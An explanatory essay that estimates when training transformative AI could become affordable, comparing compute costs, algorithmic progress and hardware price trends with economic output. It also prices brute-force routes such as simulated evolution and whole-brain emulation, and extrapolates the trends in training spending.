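# The cost of building transformative AI compared with what a future economy could afford

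## What is compared with what

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Current methods produce an AI model through one very large computation, called the training run. One way to estimate whether and when anyone will build transformative AI is to compare the cost of that computation with the money available for it. The cost falls as chips become cheaper and as researchers find methods that need less computation. The money available grows with the economy and with the share of the economy spent on AI. The affordability date is the first year in which the cost is below the money available.

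The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which an AI system can meet in several ways. It might do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms the world. It might be a surveillance or weapons technology with an equally large effect. Or it might perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, for roughly what it would cost to employ people. This last condition depends on running costs, so a system that could do most jobs but cost $10,000 an hour to run would not meet it, however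 little its training had cost.

Readers tend to picture transformative AI as a smaller change than the term is meant to describe. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributes this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much milder change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they shifted far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition affects the cost comparison because a less capable system would presumably need less computation and become affordable sooner.

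### Four costs

Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Converting FLOP to dollars requires the hardware's price-performance, which is the number of FLOP one dollar buys. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates this as the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, times the fraction of that speed achieved in training, times 3,600 seconds, divided by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At a quarter of that speed and a rent of $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15 to 35% of peak speed in the main phase of training and rents of $1.50 to $3, so the same run would cost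 between $12 million and $56 million, a range of about a factor of five even when the FLOP count is known exactly.

The training cost covers only the computation in the final training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That estimate includes only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. The paper estimates that buying the same hardware outright cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. The purchase is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. The lower figure makes sense only if the chips can be used for other paying work before and after the run. If a run were so large that it needed most of the world's chips, built for the purpose, the purchase price would be the better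 guide.

The company that trains a model is often not the one that buys the chips. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had capital expenditure of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, although its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, because it rents the chips. The cloud companies buy them and recover the expense through the rent, so adding the cloud companies' investment to the developers' computing bills counts the same chips twice. This arrangement is starting to change, because Anthropic now plans to buy the chips itself for some data centres that others operate.

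All-in development cost is the training cost plus experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run once experiments and failures are included, and found that research staff made up 29 to 49% of the total cost for four well-known models. Denain and Wu later used company accounts to estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. That implies that total spending on research computing was between four and ten times spending on final runs, excluding salaries. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a company's research budget also covers basic research and models it never releases. But a forecaster who wants to know what it takes to develop a new model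 probably wants the larger multiple, because it includes the exploratory work that new models depend on.

Training cost and development cost can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

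Running cost is the cost of using a model once it exists, and it grows with the number of users. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025, $4.1 billion on research computing, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Transformative AI also has to pass the running-cost test in Karnofsky's clause about wages, and a model that is affordable to train could still fail it.

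### The affordability condition

Estimates of affordability share one inequality, whatever they put into it:

required FLOP ÷ (algorithmic gain × FLOP per dollar) ≤ spending share × output

The left side is a cost in dollars. Required FLOP means the computation that training would need with the methods of some base year. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of ability, then reduces that amount. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts the standard early measurement, which used AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained later models until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and by 2019 the best of them needed about 44 times fewer FLOP, a halving roughly every 16 months.

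The right side is the budget. Output is the yearly value of the goods and services an economy produces, measured as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. The spending share is the fraction of output spent on the AI effort. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, the best-known estimate of this kind, the share may rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

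Meeting the condition means that someone could pay for the computation, but that alone would not produce the AI. Cotra asked, in Epoch AI's paraphrase, when the necessary computation might become attainable for an AI project, and treated the answer as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, says it would also take researchers, experiments, and some way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the tasks that matter. The date when the computation becomes affordable is therefore too early as a forecast if those prove harder than expected, and too late if someone finds a route that needs far less computation.

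Costs and budgets in this field differ by such large factors that it is easier to work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Divide the left side of the inequality by the right and take the logarithm to base 10, and the result is the gap. Multiplication turns into addition, so the gap shrinks each year by the sum of four growth rates:

gap after t years = gap today − t × (a + p + s + y)

Let a, p, s and y be the yearly growth of algorithmic gain, FLOP per dollar, spending share and output, all in orders of magnitude. For example, 3% yearly growth is log10(1.03), or about 0.013 orders of magnitude. If these rates stay constant, the number of years until the gap closes is today's gap divided by a + p + s + y.

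The same calculation works on historical data. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used growth rates of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for training computation and 0.12 for price-performance, which implies that dollar cost grew by 0.58 orders of magnitude a year. Fitting a line to the costs of 124 systems gave 0.51, which is close enough given the uncertainty in the inputs.

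A gap of six orders of magnitude is a realistic example. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, which is a million times a budget of $1 trillion.

| What changes | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to close a gap of six |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows 3% a year | 0.013 | 467 |
| Output grows 30% a year | 0.114 | 53 |
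| Price of computation halves every 2.5 years | 0.120 | 50 |
| Price halves every 2.5 years, output grows 3% | 0.133 | 45 |
| Price halves every 2.5 years, output grows 30% | 0.234 | 26 |
| Price halves every 2.5 years, required FLOP halves every 16 months | 0.346 | 17.3 |
| The same, and output grows 3% | 0.359 | 16.7 |

Ordinary economic growth does little to close the gap between the cost of transformative AI and what the economy could afford. Growth alone would take almost five centuries to close it. When the price of computation is also falling, growth cuts about five years from a wait of fifty, and when algorithms improve as well, it cuts about seven months. So the faster the technology improves, the less economic growth matters. Growth becomes important if technical progress stalls or if growth itself is extremely fast. At 30% a year, growth would narrow the gap about as much as the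 falling price of chips does. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, and the estimates that include such growth derive it from AI's effect on production.

Recent rates are much higher than any in the table. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year and its efficiency by a factor of 3.0. Together, these increase effective compute, which is FLOP adjusted for better algorithms, by a factor of about 10.7 a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. At that rate, a gap of six orders of magnitude would close in under six years. But part of the growth comes from companies spending a larger share of output on AI, which cannot continue indefinitely.

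Suppose the spending share starts at 0.01% of output and doubles every year up to a ceiling of 1%, while the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and output grows by 3% a year. The share reaches its ceiling in under seven years, which closes two of the six orders of magnitude. Falling prices and growing output close the other four at 0.133 orders of magnitude a year, which takes 30 years from the start. It would take 45 years with a constant share and 14 with no ceiling. If the share doubled only every three years, it would still take 30 years, because the share would still reach its ceiling before then. Over a long period, the height of the ceiling matters and the speed at which spending reaches it hardly does, but over five or ten years the speed matters more, and the rise in spending can outweigh everything else.

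GPT-4 cost $40 million. In 2021, 1% of US GDP was $233 billion, about 5,800 times as much, so spending had room to rise by a little under four orders of magnitude.

### Which dollars, and whose output

Both sides of the inequality have to be in the same dollars. Real dollars have constant purchasing power, while nominal dollars are those on the price tag and lose value with inflation. With real growth of 3% and inflation of 2%, nominal output grows by about 5.1% a year. If nominal output is compared with a cost in real dollars, growth appears to close a gap of six orders of magnitude in 280 years instead of 467, but the difference is due entirely to inflation. Using nominal dollars on both sides avoids this error, because inflation also slows the fall in the nominal price of computation.

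The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so using world output instead of US output multiplies the budget once by four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. The gap takes four or five years to close by that much at 0.133 orders of magnitude a year, and about seven months at the recent pace. World output is the natural measure of what a civilisation could do if it acted together. But no government can tax it, and national output is more realistic for a single state or the companies within it.

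### Able to pay, willing to pay, able to buy

A budget can fall short in three ways. The first is that the economy can't pay at all. Karnofsky's figure of a million trillion dollars was far more than the total wealth of the world, so no government or company could have paid it in 2021, whatever it decided. That could change only if the economy became richer or the computation became cheaper.

Far below that limit, spending depends on what someone would choose to pay. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That sum covers running costs as well as research, and it is a small fraction of 1% of American output, so the country could afford more. Whether a company spends more depends on what it expects to earn. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts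 for computing capacity, 70% of which cannot be cancelled. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the contracts amount to more than thirteen years of revenue. A ceiling on the spending share is usually a guess about how much companies would be willing to spend, so it can change when their expectations do.

Physical supply also limits how much computation money can buy. Factories can make only so many chips, and the chips need buildings and electricity. For buyers in a hurry, the first effect of this limit is a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 2.08 to 1.72. The investment-research site Sacra reports that the company attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. In the terms of the inequality, FLOP per dollar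 fell because demand had outgrown supply. An estimate that multiplies the spending share by a hundred within a few years but keeps the price of computation on its old trend will therefore overstate how much computation the money buys. The problem is smaller over several decades, because there is time to build factories and power stations.

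## Brute-force upper bounds: simulating evolution or a scanned brain

Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train transformative AI, so any figure for required FLOP in the affordability condition is partly a guess. An amount that ought to be enough is easier to estimate. Evolution produced human intelligence once, so a computer that repeated the relevant part of evolution should be able to produce it again. A faithful enough copy of a human brain on a computer should also be intelligent. In principle, neither method requires anyone to understand how intelligence works. Both take immense resources, and their prices are upper bounds on the cost of human-level AI, because a civilisation rich enough to pay for either should be able to build it without finding a cheaper way.

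### How much computation evolution used

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution to AI. The first is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second, more specific argument is that engineers could run an artificial version of natural selection, in which a program generates many candidate brains, tests them, keeps the best, varies them and repeats the process. This requires computers fast enough to match the search that natural selection carried out, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that is.

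Shulman and Bostrom left most of the history of life out of their estimate of the computation needed to simulate evolution. An engineer with electric power doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, and the insights that matter for AI are arguably in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Most of the computation in the search goes to testing candidates, because that means running their brains, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, together they have 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, since fewer than 10^7 people were alive at any time before agriculture.

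The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the Hodgkin-Huxley model, while models that lump neurons together take 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple one. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and they concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would not close the gap.

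The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is too small by a factor of a thousand. Multiplying 10^25 neurons by a speed-up of 10^9 and by 1 FLOP per second per neuron, the least demanding model they mention, gives 10^34 FLOP per second. Both figures are rates, so over a year of about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the whole computation comes to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP with the lower end corrected.

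Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total directly, as one of six ways of guessing the required FLOP. Her "evolution anchor" has three inputs:

1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive today. She takes 10^21 animals of this size as the average population over the whole period.
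3. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. She assumes that its nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP per second.

The second and third inputs together give 10^25 FLOP for every second of evolution. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Without rounding, the total would be 2 × 10^41 FLOP, a negligible difference at this scale.

Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two estimates agree only if a neuron model that needs little compute is good enough. Cotra allows roughly 30 FLOP per second for each of a nematode's 300 or so neurons. If a simulation needed Hodgkin-Huxley detail, Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count would imply about 4 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times Cotra's total.

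### The price

Cotra estimates that simulating one second of evolution would take 10^25 FLOP, as much as the training run priced earlier at about $22 million. Simulating all 10^16 seconds would therefore cost about $2 × 10^23. Rounding the price to 10^18 FLOP per dollar gives $10^23. Paying that would take all of world output, about $115 trillion a year, for some 870 million years.

Better hardware would greatly reduce this cost. Cotra's forecast assumes that price-performance stops improving at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, a million times today's level, at which point the cost would be $10^17. A civilisation willing to spend 1% of one year's output would need an annual output of $10^19, about 87,000 times the present figure. Reaching that would take 385 years at 3% annual growth, or 43 years at 30%.

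The table shows how many years from now 1% of yearly world output would cover the cost. In the rows with improving hardware, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. At that pace, hardware takes 50 years to reach Cotra's limit, which is why the entry for 30% growth is 47 years rather than 43.

| Technical progress | No growth | 3% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 852 years | 96 years |
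| Hardware improves up to the limit | never | 385 years | 47 years |
| Hardware improves without limit | 91 years | 82 years | 47 years |
| Hardware improves, and required FLOP halves every 16 months | 32 years | 30 years | 24 years |

As with the smaller gap in the earlier example, ordinary economic growth makes little difference while technology keeps improving. The scenario in which a distant, very rich civilisation pays for brute force therefore applies only if hardware and algorithms have stopped improving while the economy still grows. The last row of the table is the least certain because its 16-month halving time comes from image recognition, and nobody has measured the equivalent for artificial evolution.

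### Why the cost could be higher or lower

Cotra's figure covers only the computation in animals' brains, but a simulation would also have to compute the world they live in. How much this adds depends on how detailed that world has to be. If it needed as much computation as the brains, the total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^25 FLOP per second comes to 2 × 10^12 for every square of ten metres by ten, about the power of a modest graphics card. That might be enough for large animals. But shared among 10^21 worms, it is only 10^4 FLOP per second each, too little to simulate much of a worm's body or the soil around it. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP per second would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP. Once hardware has stopped improving, an economy growing at 3% a year would take another 545 years to afford those seven extra orders of magnitude.

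Shulman and Bostrom thought a realistic world was probably unnecessary. AI programs already develop in abstract settings such as games and theorem proving, and an environment built to reward abstract reasoning could well work better than a copy of nature. The designer would then deliberately choose a world that takes less compute to simulate. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for calling 10^41 FLOP an upper bound. The method was credible because evolution had already produced humans. Evolution in an artificial environment is a different process, so that precedent no longer guarantees success.

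Other shortcuts could save far more than simulating the environment would cost. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Cotra adds that populations were probably much larger than an efficient search needs, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total saving and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. At the hardware limit, even five would cut the bill from $10^17 to $10^12, which is less than 1% of world output today, and remove the 385-year wait for the economy to grow enough.

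Machine learning provides some evidence that far less computation could be enough. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution. Cotra points out that if its training method had been no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. She estimated a probability of about 10% that transformative AI would need more computation than the evolution anchor with the methods of 2020, and could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. She chose not to lower the anchor to reflect the shortcuts, partly to compensate for computation she had left out, such as that needed to simulate the DNA of early animals.

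The remaining objection is that Earth may have been lucky to evolve intelligence. Everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution here doesn't show that it was likely. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, then repeating evolution reliably would mean simulating about a million Earths, raising the cost about a millionfold. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, the chance is one in 10^1000, and no amount of economic growth would make the simulation affordable.

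Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how observers should reason about themselves, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers. Observers who evolved will always find that evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was, so on this view our existence is no evidence that it was easy. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if evolving intelligence were easy, so adding this assumption makes it almost certain that it wasn't extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable, and they looked for evidence that counts even without the self-indication assumption.

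Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved intelligence independently of humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus intelligence is evidence that evolving a complex nervous system from a simple one isn't extraordinarily difficult. It doesn't show that the first nervous system was easy to evolve, since neurons evolved only once.

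The other evidence is when humans appeared. Suppose evolution had to pass through n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. Among planets that complete all n steps, the chance of finishing within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven such steps and about 1% with twenty. A long series of such steps is therefore unlikely, but the calculation puts no limit on how improbable each of a few steps was. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not defeat it. So 10^41 FLOP is a fair estimate for one run of evolution, but the number of runs needed remains uncertain.

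### The computer for a copied brain

Copying a brain avoids the search. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model that reproduces its internal workings as well as its behaviour. The standard early estimate comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They multiplied the number of parts to simulate by the FLOP each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. For example, an electrophysiological model has 10^15 compartments, each needing 1,000 FLOP per step at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP per second.

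Sandberg and Bostrom then asked when a project could afford such a computer. The dates are much earlier if the price of computation falls tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, than if it falls tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers. The table gives the earlier and the later date for each budget. Sandberg and Bostrom state the dates for $1 million and the number of years to subtract for $1 billion.

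| Level of detail | FLOP per second | Affordable for $1 million | Affordable for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 | 1997–2004 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| Proteins and metabolites | 10^26 | 2048–2093 | 2037–2074 |
| Positions and states of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063–2119 | 2052–2100 |
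| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

The level of detail required affects the date more than the budget does. Needing electrophysiology rather than spiking neurons delays emulation by 14 or 26 years, while a thousandfold larger budget brings it forward by 11 or 19. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that electrophysiology might be enough, which would make human emulation possible before the middle of the century. They held budgets fixed, but economic growth would have changed little, because output growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to increase tenfold. A later probabilistic model from the Future of Humanity Institute drew the budget at random between $1 million and $1 billion, so it did not cover an all-out effort by a civilisation either. Spending 1% of world output instead of $1 million would bring the dates forward by about 22 or 39 years.

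We can now compare these forecasts with actual prices. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, and about 10^19 FLOP per second. (The roadmap's inputs for spiking neurons also multiply to 10^19, ten times the figure in its table.) Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $350 million a year. A project with $1 billion can afford that, so the slower trend has held up reasonably well for spiking neurons. The faster trend, under which $1 million would have been enough by 2019, was much too optimistic. Simulating electrophysiology would take a thousand times as many chips, which would cost about $350 billion a year, or only 0.3% of world output, if that many were available.

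Running costs are a separate problem. At the same rent, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and under Karnofsky's clause about wages, an AI that cost $10,000 an hour would already not count as transformative. An hour of simulated brain time would cost even more, because the simulation would run slower than a real brain. Memory and the connections between chips limit the speed more than arithmetic does, since the chips spend most of their time moving data and waiting for it. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that modelled all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, even though it had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain and used a wiring diagram extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan.

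### The scan

An emulation also needs data from a real brain, beginning with its connectome, the map of all its neurons and their connections. To make one, researchers cut the brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace every neuron through the stack of images. People then correct the software's errors, a step called proofreading.

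A large country could afford the microscopes needed to scan a human brain. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculate that the most economical electron microscope they compared, at $500,000, would take about 333,000 years to image one. Finishing in ten years would require about 33,000 of these microscopes, at a total cost of about $17 billion. A slower system from 2020 would need about eleven times as many machines at half the price each, for a total of $90 billion. Neither total includes buildings, staff or preparing the slices. The raw images would take up 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes), which would cost about $2.3 billion to store at 2023 disk prices.

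Proofreading made the whole scan look unaffordable. A 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation, estimated that a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scales this up by brain volume to $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain. The upper figure is about two years of American output. The mouse brain would take 300,000 to a million person-years of labour. Scaled up in the same way, a human brain would take 0.8 to 2.6 billion person-years, equal to a year's work by a large part of the world's workforce.

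If this price stayed fixed, 1% of world output would cover it after 97 to 133 years of 3% growth, but it would probably rise because proofreaders' wages would increase as the economy became richer. Growth makes a fixed quantity of machinery easier to afford, but it helps much less with work that people have to do by hand. A hand-corrected scan, unlike a simulated evolution, could therefore remain unaffordable even in a much wealthier world.

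Automation has changed this part of the estimate most. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google Research, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If proofreading is 97% of the cost and the rest doesn't change, that alone would cut the cost of a human scan to between $0.8 trillion and $2.5 trillion, mostly for imaging and other work. Two other methods could reduce the cost further. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its smallest parts, and protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour to make tracing easier. With these advances, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Multiplying by about a thousand gives roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one, once the microscopes are paid for.

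That estimate could easily be too low. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume, and imaging costs depend on volume. The trend in cost per neuron is also a poor guide. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), shows it heading towards $1 by 2030. At that price a human brain would cost $86 billion. But to get there by 2030, the cost per neuron would have to fall nearly six times as fast as it has since 1986, and the neurons of small animals are much easier to trace. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

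### What money does not yet buy

Chips, disks and microscopes get cheaper or faster over time, and software is replacing human proofreaders. The least predictable cost is that of finding out how the neurons behave. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a working model also requires data on how strongly each one responds and how it changes with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo, points out that even a perfect scan is useless without a functional model to run it on.

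In small animals, researchers can fit such a model to recordings of neural activity. This doesn't work for the whole brain in mammals, because tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve individual cells only to about 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no foreseeable method that could record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed. Researchers would instead have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably or which biological details matter.

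The fruit fly's connectome is complete, and an ordinary gaming computer can simulate its brain. Yet the 2024 model that Schons describes reproduced feeding and grooming with most of the brain silenced, and it could not fly or learn. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main constraints on emulation, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of data more fundamental. Emulation therefore needs more scientific insight than the phrase "brute force" suggests, and until someone supplies that insight, the price of the computer and the scan isn't a true upper bound.

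Schons guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, if a convincing emulation of a small animal comes first. He says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. He also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because much of it is physical work on tissue, limited by the speed of the chemistry. Even at ten times the cost, the project would need less than 1% of one year's world output at today's level. A richer world could pay for more attempts at once, but the date depends mainly on how long the biological work takes.

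## Extending the spending trend until it meets the size of the economy

One method is to measure how fast the cost of developers' largest training runs has been growing, then work out when it would exceed what a company or a country could pay. The growth has to slow down by that date. Unlike pricing a simulated evolution or a copied brain, this method doesn't require a guess at what would be enough to produce intelligence.

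Suppose that the computation in the largest run grows by c orders of magnitude a year, FLOP per dollar by p and output by y. The cost of the largest run then grows by c − p, and if the ceiling is a fixed share of output:

years until the ceiling = log10(ceiling today ÷ cost today) ÷ (c − p − y)

Economic growth delays the date when the rising cost meets the size of the economy, because the economy is getting larger too. In the affordability condition, growth brings the date forward.

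### The trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet had in 2012. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

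When a paper described its model fully, OpenAI counted the operations used in training. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and by the chips' speed, which it usually assumed was a third of their peak. For AlexNet the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error next to a 300,000-fold rise. The estimate of past growth was therefore fairly solid, but it was uncertain how long the growth would last.

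Better chips explained some of the growth in compute, but most of it came from using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the hardware behind the largest runs had cost a few million dollars to buy. It concluded that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if compute kept growing more than tenfold a year and prices stayed constant, spending would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in about five years.

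Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated how long various budgets could sustain the trend. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI had first published, and assumed that the price of computation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. On these assumptions, the cost of the largest run grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run.

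A private company might spend $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, and the trend would reach that amount in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and the trend would reach that in five to six years. Specialised hardware that made computation another thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years, and could easily stop sooner if AI research proved less profitable than people hoped.

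Carey calculated that a tenfold increase in computation takes 0.97 years, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude per year. With this corrected, the $200 billion run arrives after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The correction hardly matters, and neither does the exact ceiling, since a budget ten times larger extends the trend by only a little over a year. When costs grow this fast, even a very rough estimate of what someone could afford gives a fairly precise date.

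Carey also used these dates to test a prediction by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware. On Carey's figures, private companies would already have been unable to afford the trend by the end of those five years, and the US government could have funded it for about one more year.

### A training run that costs a year's GDP

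In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line until a single training run would cost as much as US GDP. They kept the 3.4-month doubling and priced the computation at Google's advertised rent for its own AI chips, assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. They assumed that GDP would grow by 3% a year from its 2019 level. They deliberately used low prices to avoid overstating the problem. Their method puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million, although they thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate.

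The extended trend line is at about $450 million at the end of 2021. In October 2022 it passes $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory. In May 2023 it passes $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it passes US GDP. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every four years, the line reaches GDP in November 2026 instead, and if it doubles every two years, in May 2027. Economic growth of 3% a year from the start of 2022 delays the crossing by only about three weeks.

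The supply of chips would have limited the trend before the size of the economy did. The CSET report estimates that about 35 million AI chips were reaching data centres each year. If the trend had continued, by December 2025 a single training run would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years. If the supply estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, that date would move by only a year.

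Lohn and Musser argued that nobody would spend a year's GDP on one model, so the spending trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They inferred that progress would come to depend more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular applications. They therefore recommended that governments invest in skilled researchers and not simply try to outspend rivals on computing.

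June 2026 passed without a training run anywhere near that price. The trend line was already far too high in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Its value for that date was about $9 billion, over two hundred times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. Pricing GPT-4 at cloud rental rates, as Lohn and Musser would have done, might double that estimate, but the trend line would still be about a hundred times too high.

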